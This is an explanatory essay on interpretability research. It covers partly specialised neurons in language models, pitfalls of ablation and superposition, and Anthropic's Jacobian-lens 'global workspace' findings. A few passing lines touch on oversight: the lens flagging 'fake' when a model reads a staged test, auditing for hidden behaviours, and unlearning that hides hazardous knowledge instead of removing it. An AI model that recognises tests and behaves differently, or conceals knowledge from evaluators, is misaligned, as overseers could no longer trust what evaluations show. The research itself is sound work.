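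Overlap counts every connection equally, but some connections affect a circuit's performance more than others. The form tasks may therefore share a few influential connections without sharing many overall. Still, a score of 0.11 is low, so this is evidence that the circuits are partly similar, not that they form a single language module. The 46-task study found a much clearer separation for language, but it looked only at the most influential neurons. Hanna and colleagues needed far more than 0.1% of the model to preserve most of its performance when they built circuits out of neurons.

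Methods borrowed directly from brain imaging have given less consistent results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) selected units whose activity differed between false-belief and photograph stories, a contrast taken from Saxe and Kanwisher, and units whose activity differed between hard and easy sums. Across 16 models, switching off the top 1% of these units reduced performance on the matching tasks no more than switching off random units. Switching off the units selected with sums even reduced performance on tests of understanding other minds more than switching off the units selected with stories.

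This is weak evidence against specialisation, because a unit can be very active without affecting the answer. Hanna and colleagues point out that a few neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as those of others in the same layer, so comparisons of activity tend to select them whatever the task. There were also only ten stories of each kind.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used far more stories and found suggestive evidence that models use some of the same mechanisms to reason about other minds and to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Understanding implied meaning belongs partly to language and partly to social reasoning, so the border between those domains may not be sharp.

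### Searching without a list of skills

All these studies began with categories that people had chosen. A model might divide its work quite differently. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by recording how active each neuron was on each of many texts. Their algorithm sorted the neurons and the texts into matching groups at the same time, aiming to maximise

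average activation within the groups × balance of group sizes

Without the second factor, the algorithm might put almost everything into one group. It moves one neuron or text at a time to whichever group gives the highest score, and stops when no move raises the score.

In models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, the groups matched recognisable subjects such as programming, mathematics and writing. When the number of groups rose from 10 to 20, the single writing group split into creative, formal and professional writing. In the largest model, a simple classifier that used only the average activity of 15 groups identified a text's category about 82% of the time, compared with 79% when the groups came from a standard clustering method.

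The algorithm would find groups even in a model with no modules, because it must put every neuron into exactly one group and the researchers choose how many groups there are. Yu and colleagues made these rules to simplify the search, and they accept that a neuron may take part in several functions. They did not report switching the groups off. Their results show that neurons tend to be active on related texts, but not that the neurons do separate jobs.

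Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, linked skills to blocks of weights in three models from the Llama family by finding which blocks mattered for which sets of questions. The skills fell into groups that did not match psychologists' categories, such as memory and social cognition. The researchers then trained only the blocks linked to a group of skills. This changed the weights more than training the same number of random blocks, but it gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and training every block worked best.

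Bhandari and colleagues call this pattern weak localisation. Li and Subramani's results would lead us to expect it, because blocks of weights are large enough to contain parts of many skills. The pattern does not rule out specialised neurons within the blocks.

### Specialised neurons and shared machinery

The evidence suggests that parts of a language model specialise by degree rather than forming sealed modules, though the evidence for dedicated neurons is strongest for language. The contrast between domains fades as researchers include more neurons. In the 46-task study, overlap was 5.4 times as high within domains as between them for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as high for the top 5%. Some of this decline is inevitable, since longer lists of neurons from the same model must overlap more. But ablation also supports specialisation by degree. When Han and colleagues disrupted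 the top 5% of neurons for a domain in one model, accuracy fell by 43 points in that domain and by almost 17 points in others.

This kind of specialisation is compatible with the earlier search by Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, which found no neurons dedicated to particular exam subjects. A neuron can matter more for physical problems than for social ones while being active for both. Exam subjects also do not correspond to single kinds of reasoning, since a physics question may require grammar, arithmetic and a sense of how objects move.

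Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation develops because it reduces interference. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may require grammar, logic, a guess at a character's motives and an idea of where a bullet could have travelled. Separate neurons would keep these computations from corrupting one another and let training improve one without damaging the rest. Specialisation also saves energy in brains, because fewer neurons are active, but it develops in language models even though their training does not penalise the number of active neurons. The interference explanation is plausible, but the 46-task study did not test it.

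Partial specialisation makes it hard to remove one skill completely without affecting others. Li and Subramani warn that editing methods which change whole weight matrices may alter other behaviour, because many tasks use the same blocks. Targeting only the most specialised neurons would affect other behaviour less, but it could leave much of the unwanted skill in place, as it did in the 32-billion-parameter model, whose score on physical reasoning fell by less than two points.

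## How internal analysis can pick out the wrong parts

Nobody knows how a language model divides up its work, so researchers can't check their lists of neurons against the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a processor that engineers already understood completely, the MOS 6502. The Apple I used this processor, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. A simulation can track all 3,510 of the 6502's transistors, which are tiny switches.

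### Destroying transistors one at a time

Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not for others. A researcher who saw this pattern in a brain might have wrongly concluded that some parts were dedicated to a single behaviour, such as playing Donkey Kong.

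No transistor is dedicated to a single game. Each one helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that any program might use. If Donkey Kong needs that operation to start and Space Invaders doesn't, disabling the transistor will stop Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders. Disabling transistors correctly identified which ones each game needed, but the games were the wrong categories for describing what the transistors did.

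Trying more programs would expose the mistake, and Jonas and Kording expected such labels to fail on other games. The labels in the 46-task study of language models held up better in a similar test, because disrupting the neurons selected with one task also harmed other tasks in the same domain. The study's four domains could still describe what the neurons compute poorly, just as "Donkey Kong" is a poor description of an adder.

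Recording activity without changing anything was also misleading. A few transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but the five that Jonas and Kording illustrated were not directly involved in setting that brightness. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game. Changing a transistor could expose this kind of error, because if it controlled brightness, the brightness should change predictably.

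Jonas and Kording recommend trying methods on systems whose structure is known before trusting them on brains. A processor is very different from a brain, but many of the differences should make it easier to analyse. For example, it has only one type of transistor, and it behaves the same way every time.

### More concepts than neurons

Researchers who look inside a neural network have to choose which unit to study, such as single neurons, combinations of neurons or the weights that connect them. The choice matters because a network may represent more concepts than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping patterns, called superposition.

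For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. The concepts then correspond to these pairs of activations:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure how much of a concept is present, a later layer can multiply the two activations by that concept's two numbers and add the results. When only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. If the network treats negative results as zero, it gets the right answer. When A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and A and B each measure 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, their contributions cancel and both activations are zero. The arrangement therefore works well only if the concepts rarely occur together.

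Ablating single neurons would be misleading in this network. Switching off the first neuron erases A and weakens B and C by only a quarter, so the neuron would seem to represent only A, even though it helps represent all three. Rotating the axes revealed hidden modules in the networks trained on eleven small tasks, but it doesn't solve the problem here, because two neurons allow only two independent directions, too few for A, B and C to each have their own.

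Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A small network had to represent 400 concepts with 30 neurons. When the concepts were always present, the network gave 30 of them a neuron each and mostly failed at the task. As the concepts became rarer, it began to pack three concepts into two neurons, as in the triangle above, or four into three.

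Researchers often deal with superposition by training a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a long list of directions, known as features, and describes the model's activity at any moment as a combination of a few of them. For the triangle, the ideal list would have three entries. In practice the description is only approximate, so an explanation based on these features leaves out part of what the model does.

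### The return to neurons

Several studies from 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on neurons as units of analysis too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects, as in "the parents are". A circuit of about 200 neurons almost perfectly preserved the model's preference for the right verb when everything outside the circuit was held at its average activity. Circuits made of learned features needed roughly as many units.

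Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because of where researchers measured them. An MLP block computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them to produce an output. Earlier work had used the output, whereas Arora and colleagues used the activations and found circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method closed the rest of the gap. Arora and colleagues chose their circuits using 300 pairs of sentences for each sentence type and tested them on 40 others, which guards against circuits that fit only the examples used to find them.

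In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for much of what made neurons look confusing. Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately. In the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

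A neuron can respond to things that look unrelated because of how it developed. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. The essay also reinterprets a famous example from an image network, in which a car detector's signal seemed to spread into dog-detecting neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had taken this as evidence that the network was storing the car in superposition. If it were, later neurons should combine the dog neurons' signals to recover the car, but Cammarata now says none do.

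A neuron's effect on the output can also reveal a common purpose behind seemingly unrelated responses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that responds both to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the author of the Gospel of John. Both times, it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so removing one neuron at a time could wrongly suggest that none of them matters.

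*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict their behaviour. Using only a neuron's description, an AI judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But random text is an easy comparison, so a description that was much too broad could also pass. In a harder test, the researchers switched off neurons and replaced their activity with activity simulated from the descriptions. The simulated activity undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching them off.

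In one earlier study, switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a model raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A full account of a large model's computation will therefore be longer than a small one's, even if each neuron is easy to understand.

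Neurons may not be the best unit of analysis for every network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that for AlexNet, an early image network, the principal components of its activity gave more complete and understandable explanations than its neurons did. Cammarata blames flaws in the design of another old image network for its confusing neurons, and AlexNet may have similar problems.

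### Connections that do nothing useful

Knowing what each part represents is not enough to identify which parts work together, and large weights between parts can be misleading too. For *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and calculated its "virtual weights", which measure the direct effect of one token or feature on another through the residual stream.

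The stream had 256 dimensions but had to carry information about 4,096 tokens, so the tokens' directions overlapped. Overlap creates connections between unrelated things. The same happens in the triangle, where the measurement for B gives −0.5 instead of 0 when only A is present.

The model could complete words such as "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the final "E" follows the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output pointed to "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text. Other signals normally outweighed this connection, and whenever it did affect the prediction, it made the prediction worse. The researchers call such useless or harmful connections interference weights. Someone who read the weights like a computer program would think the model had learned to complete "IN" with "utions".

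The researchers estimated how much each weight changed the model's output. For some weights, they also measured whether removing the weight made the predictions better or worse. The size of a weight's effect on the output was a poor indicator of whether it helped or harmed the predictions, since both kinds of weight occurred across the whole range. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. Removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats, which is like lowering the probability of each correct token by about a tenth.

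The cleaned-up model is still complex. Removing 85% of the roughly 331 million virtual weights leaves about 50 million, which is 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers suspect that a better choice of units would make the model even sparser.

Parameter decomposition is a way to look for such units in a network's weights. It splits the weights into simpler components that add up to the original, with the aim that any one input needs only a few of them. A researcher can test the result by removing the components supposedly unnecessary for a new input and checking that the output stays the same. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that no single method will win. He considers MLP neurons fairly easy to work with already and expects parameter decomposition to be useful for attention layers.

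### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even with the right units and careful interventions, more than one explanation may fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this problem non-identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, after the statistical term for a quantity the data can't determine. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every possible circuit.

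The researchers ran each circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these as logic gates, such as an AND gate, which is on only when both its inputs are on. The 85 circuits averaged about 536 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total, and most of these explanations were incompatible with one another.

Méloux and colleagues then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. One algorithm checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. The other checks whether the first input is on without the second, or the second without the first. To test a match, the researchers replaced the neurons' activity with activity from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm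 predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm method.

Some of these explanations are probably near-duplicates, since adding a useless neuron to a working circuit produces another working circuit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so researchers have few cases they can use to rule explanations out. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, although the benefit levelled off after four gates. Language models perform far more tasks but also have far more parts. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

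*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two causes of non-identifiability. In underspecification, the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations. For example, many classifiers may fit the same recordings equally well. Restricting which explanations are allowed can help. In overdetermination, the network has several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour. A possible example is the small story-writing model that often made much the same prediction after researchers removed a circuit. More targeted interventions can help, such as switching off the suspected mechanisms separately and then together.

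### Random networks and rival methods

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many places that some were bound to look responsive by chance.

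Something similar can happen with language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an analysis of BERT, an early language model, with random weights. A simple classifier could still use the model's activity to predict, with some accuracy, whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The random network had learned nothing about opinions, but its activity carried information about the words in the sentence. Running the same analysis on a trained network and a random one shows how much of a result depends on training.

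Comparing methods is another useful check, and it revealed that Li and Subramani's two scoring methods disagreed. Two methods' results for one task can differ more than one method's results for two tasks, in which case the choice of method matters more than the difference between the tasks. Methods that agree can still be wrong, because they can miss the same neurons, such as those that are equally active on both prompts, which attribution patching misses.

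### What a partial account can predict

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who mainly wants to predict or control a system may not need their explanation to be the only correct one, as long as it correctly predicts what a change will do.

Some evidence suggests that partial accounts can do this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output. Steering models' behaviour with these neurons worked about as well as methods that require extra training, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether the feature can be used to steer it.

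Two leading research teams also now focus less on complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts.

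But a partial account is reliable only for the kinds of change that researchers have tested. Two explanations that agree on every test so far may lead to different predictions about a new situation. In their work on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap also examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An account of such a method could be right that the model will fail a test of that knowledge but wrong that the knowledge is gone.

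## How separate abilities share information

Specialized abilities are of little use if none of them can use another's results. A trip planner, for example, can't price a trip unless the part that adds up the costs receives the route.

If 20 specialists each stored their results in their own format, linking every specialist directly to every other would require 380 translations, one from each specialist to each of the other 19. With a common format, they would need only 40, one for writing and one for reading per specialist.

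### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that specialised processors in the brain share information through a common channel, the global workspace. In his theory, the processors for vision, language, movement and other functions work in parallel and largely independently. The workspace holds a small amount of information that all of them can use.

*A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) divides the process into three parts. In uptake, some of the specialists' information enters the workspace. In broadcast, that information goes to a wide range of specialists. In processing, the workspace itself combines and changes what it holds, one step at a time. A driver who hears a siren can look in the mirror, pull over and mention it to a passenger, because the information reaches the systems for vision, movement and speech. *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory*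 (2020) points out that such coordination can solve problems that no single specialist could.

Baars also proposed that information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace. Not everyone accepts that claim, but his account of how specialists share information does not depend on it.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, summarise the neuronal version of global workspace theory that they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In this version, the workspace consists of neurons with long-distance connections. These neurons are densest in parts of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes. The parietal and frontal lobes also contain the multiple-demand network. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus that a person notices, activity suddenly spreads through many regions and sustains itself, which the researchers call ignition. A stimulus too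 weak to notice produces only local activity that soon dies away. The workspace also has limited capacity, which would explain why people absorbed in one task can fail to see a person in a gorilla suit.

The theory is loose enough that very simple systems may satisfy it. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a network that meets the theory's functional criteria with two outer neurons connected to a small workspace. It also notes that researchers have no agreed formal test for whether a system has a workspace, so a claim to have found a workspace is informative only if it specifies which properties the system has.

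### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that something like a workspace had formed in their Claude models during training, without anyone designing it (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). People can usually put their conscious thoughts into words, so the researchers looked for internal states that make a model more likely to produce a particular word at some point, not necessarily as the next word.

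Their method, the Jacobian lens, has two steps. The first measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer typically affects the last layer:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the list of numbers in the stream at layer l and token position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The fraction is a table, called a Jacobian, of how much each number in the last layer would change if each number at layer l rose slightly. The researchers averaged these tables over positions and over 1,000 passages of text. The second step applies the average to a particular state:

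word scores = softmax(W × norm(J(l) × h(l, t)))

Multiplying the state by J(l) estimates what the state would typically contribute to the last layer. The norm function rescales the result, and W, the table the model uses on its last layer, converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The highest-scoring tokens are those the state generally makes the model more likely to produce.

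The averaging separates a general disposition from an effect that occurs in only one context. Suppose a nudge in one direction raises the score for "Paris" by 3 in one passage and lowers it by 3 in another, so its average effect is zero. A nudge in a different direction that raises the score by 1 in both passages has an average effect of 1, so the lens would associate that direction with "Paris". *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) confirmed in several open models that the lens favours directions whose effects stay consistent across contexts and later positions.

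In one test, a model completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the Jacobian lens finds it in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. *J-Space* (2026) tried a similar prompt on a small open model with 34 layers, and the lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24. The older logit lens, which leaves out J(l) and applies W directly to the intermediate state, did not show "spider" until after layer 26.

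### The J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that the lens associates with that token. There are more of these vectors than dimensions in the stream, so a combination of enough of them could reproduce any activity at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limited the number. They defined the J-space as the set of all states that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together with no negative weights:

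state = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₂₅v₂₅ + remainder

The v's are J-lens vectors and the a's are their weights. Everything before the remainder is the state's J-space component. The same neurons carry both this component and the remainder, so the J-space is not a separate place in the model.

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activity. The lens began to show meaningful words a little over a third of the way through the layers. It showed things such as an error in a piece of code, or "fake" when the model was reading a staged test. In the last few layers, it mostly showed the token the model was about to produce.

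Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, suggests why a common format would develop. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), he gives the example of a model that retrieves "basketball" as soon as it processes the name "Michael Jordan", before it is clear whether the fact will matter. Many later computations might need the fact, so it helps if they can all read it from the same direction. Nanda adds that a concept which only one circuit produces and only one other uses may not need the shared direction.

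The model's wiring fits this explanation. In the middle layers, MLP blocks amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads specialised in copying J-space content from one token position to another. The researchers tested these heads by adding a concept to the model's activity and asking the model to name it. Switching off the most specialised 1% of heads cut the success rate from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads did not lower it.

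### Replacing one concept with another

To test whether the model uses these representations, Gurnee and colleagues swapped them. They measured how much of each of two J-lens vectors a state contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the state unchanged. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 legs to 6. Across 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step, swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

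Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer directly, which suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer. If the vector for "ant" had already contained a little of the answer "6", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

The researchers also found directions for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, and split each into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component typically carried only 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it redirected the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder redirected the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also stopped the new concept from entering the J-space later.

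A shared representation should serve many purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes using the same edit to replace "France" with "China" while the model answered four different questions. Its answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the same edit should not have changed all four answers.

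The full experiment used countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four kinds of question, with 12 swaps per question, for a total of 192 trials. The swap produced the matching answer in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101, or 53%.

At ordinary strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, 34 of 96 with months and animals combined, and none of 48 with numbers. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The evidence that many computations share a representation is therefore strong for countries and much weaker for the other categories.

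The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for number words. Some numbers do appear in the J-space. When Opus 4.5, a larger Claude model, worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42 and then 49 at successively later layers.

### Automatic and flexible processing

Much of what a language model does seems not to need the J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a question about the passage. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still notice a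 French sentence in the middle of the Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space during all of these tasks, so finding a concept there does not prove that the model is using it. The model evidently used another source of information about the language to continue the text.

Information can also enter the J-space on demand. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model text with lines of a fixed width. When the model just continued the text, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties in the J-space changed the answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the same replacement changed the answer from F to S. The replacement did not affect where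 the model broke its lines.

The researchers then tried suppressing the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position across a band of layers. They spared the vectors for words the model was already likely to say next, so that they would disrupt its reasoning without simply blocking its answer. In the strongest version of the test, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell to nearly zero. The model still did about as well as before at judging whether a review was positive, picking the odd one out, answering multiple-choice questions and finding an answer in a passage.

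Without its J-space, the model kept only some forms of simple recall. Its scores on multiple-choice questions about facts held up, but its scores on trivia questions without a list of answers fell below those of an intact Haiku 4.5, as did its scores on translation, summarising and writing sonnets. A fluent translator might call translation automatic, so the human sense of "automatic" is a poor guide to what a model can do without its J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining automatic processing in a model as whatever works without the J-space. This definition is clear, but it can't be used to predict which tasks will survive, and the researchers say they have no general way to do so.

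Suppressing the J-space reduced performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its reasoning. To work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 silently, the model has to keep 21 available until a later layer can double it, then keep 42 available for the final addition. If it writes "4 + 17 = 21", it can read 21 back from the text. Each step then needs only one operation, so the model depends less on the J-space to carry results between operations.

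### What the lens misses

The lens can show only concepts that are expressed as a single token. "Photosynthesis" takes several tokens, so the lens shows only "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a variant that averages the model's activity just before a given word would appear. This variant detected concepts of one to four tokens about equally well, but someone has to choose the words in advance.

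A list of words also leaves out how the concepts are related. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the J-space of three open models distinguished such sentences. A simple classifier could tell who did what almost perfectly from the full residual stream. Given only the J-space component, it did worse than with an equally large set of random directions. Removing the ten most active lens directions specifically harmed the model's ability to track roles in only one of the three models.

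This limits what the J-space can explain about coordination. Few tasks need only a list of concepts. A planner given "train", "bus" and "replace" also needs information about which vehicle is replacing the other. In the models that Dawlah and colleagues studied, that information seems to travel mostly outside the J-space. Later layers can also use the rest of the residual stream, so the J-space is at most one of several channels.

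It is also unclear how well the findings apply to other models. Nanda reproduced the main results in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but was not convinced of every detail about the J-space's structure. *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory* reports an objection from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who found no clear division into early, workspace and output layers in open models analysed with Anthropic's own code.

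Global workspace theory describes separate, specialised processors that communicate through the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues found no evidence that the model outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules, which is the biggest gap in the comparison with the brain. They also don't know what determines which information enters the J-space. The partly specialised neurons in the 46-task study could be these specialised processors, but only if they exchange results through the J-space.

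### Dehaene and Naccache's comparison and tests

Dehaene and Naccache consider the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. Like the brain's workspace, it holds a small selection of information that the system can report and use for many purposes, while routine processing goes on elsewhere. They point out several differences between the two, and the Anthropic team ran new experiments in response to some of their questions.

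Gurnee and colleagues tested whether information enters the J-space suddenly, as in ignition, by mixing the input codes for two countries in different proportions. In the early layers, the model's activity changed gradually with the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it switched sharply from one country to the other. This resembles ignition, but activity outside the J-space also became sharply divided, only slightly later.

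Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active concepts was a lot, because people can usually hold only three or four items in mind. But many of the 25 words describe the same thing. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens detected about six of them across all the workspace layers, and only one or two in any single layer.

Other differences come from how the two systems are built. In the brain, signals can circulate through the same loops for as long as a thought lasts, and Dehaene and Naccache expect the workspace to have its own type of neuron. A transformer goes through its layers once for each token, and its J-space uses the same neurons as the rest of its processing. Later layers can build on the results of earlier ones, which partly replaces repeated loops over time, and a model can continue a line of reasoning by writing text and reading it back.

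They proposed running on models the tests that researchers use to study consciousness in people:

- In the local-global test, people hear sequences of sounds such as AAAAB. The brain can detect a change from one sound to the next even during sleep, but detecting a break in the pattern of whole sequences requires consciousness.
- In trace conditioning, a person or animal learns to connect two events separated by a short gap. For a model, the first word of a sequence might determine the last, with unrelated words between them. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impaired the model's predictions when the gap was long but not when the two words were next to each other.
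- In the inclusion/exclusion test, a passage hints at a concept such as France, and the model must either name it or name a different country. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected naming it, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it.
- Tests of self-monitoring would check whether the J-space represents the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge.

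The results so far suggest that a model needs the J-space to connect information across a gap and to hold back an obvious answer. Both abilities help a model coordinate its skills, whether or not they have anything to do with consciousness.

### Specialists by design

Some language models have separate specialists built in. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and chooses a few of them. In a common version with two chosen experts,

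output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x)

where x is the residual stream at that token's position, E₁(x) and E₂(x) are what the two experts compute from it, and the weights g₁ and g₂ depend on their scores. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the others do no work on that token. This lets developers make a model much larger without a matching increase in the computation for each token.

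Routing selects which parts of a model work on a token, while the J-space carries information that many parts can use, and a model could need both. An expert gets the results of experts in earlier layers through the residual stream, just as an ordinary MLP block would, so a model divided into experts still needs a format they can all use.

Dividing a model into experts doesn't guarantee that each expert will have a recognisable skill. Developers usually don't assign subjects to experts, and they often train the router to spread work evenly among them. In 2024, Mixtral's developers reported seeing no obvious relationship between the subject of a text and the experts that processed it in their open model, which has eight experts in each layer. The router's choices did reflect some features of syntax, such as indentation in computer code.

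## How learned skills transfer and combine on new tasks

A shared format lets one skill use another's results, but people and models can still fail to combine what they know on an unfamiliar task. In related work, psychologists have long studied how much practice on one task improves performance on another. They call this improvement near transfer when the tasks are alike and far transfer when they are not.

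If people can do many kinds of tasks because of one general mechanism that practice can strengthen, training on almost any demanding task should help with the others. If they rely on separate skills, training should help only with tasks that use the skills they practiced.

### Transfer in people

In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles. Their estimates of larger rectangles and other shapes improved too, but only about a third to a half as much. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share identical elements. Learning to add helps with long multiplication because long multiplication includes addition. Many teachers at the time believed instead that subjects such as Latin strengthened the mind as a whole. Thorndike and Woodworth never said exactly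 what counted as an element, so their theory could explain almost any result after the fact.

Brain training is a modern test of far transfer. People practise tasks such as remembering longer and longer sequences, hoping to improve their reasoning as well. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet and colleagues (2019) pooled the results of many earlier reviews and found that memory training improved performance on other memory tests. Its effects on abilities such as reasoning and language were small or absent, and fell to zero once the researchers accounted for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results. The same was true of far transfer from video games, music lessons and chess.

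People who know they have had training may expect to do better and try harder, which is a placebo effect. A good study therefore gives its comparison group another activity that seems just as useful.

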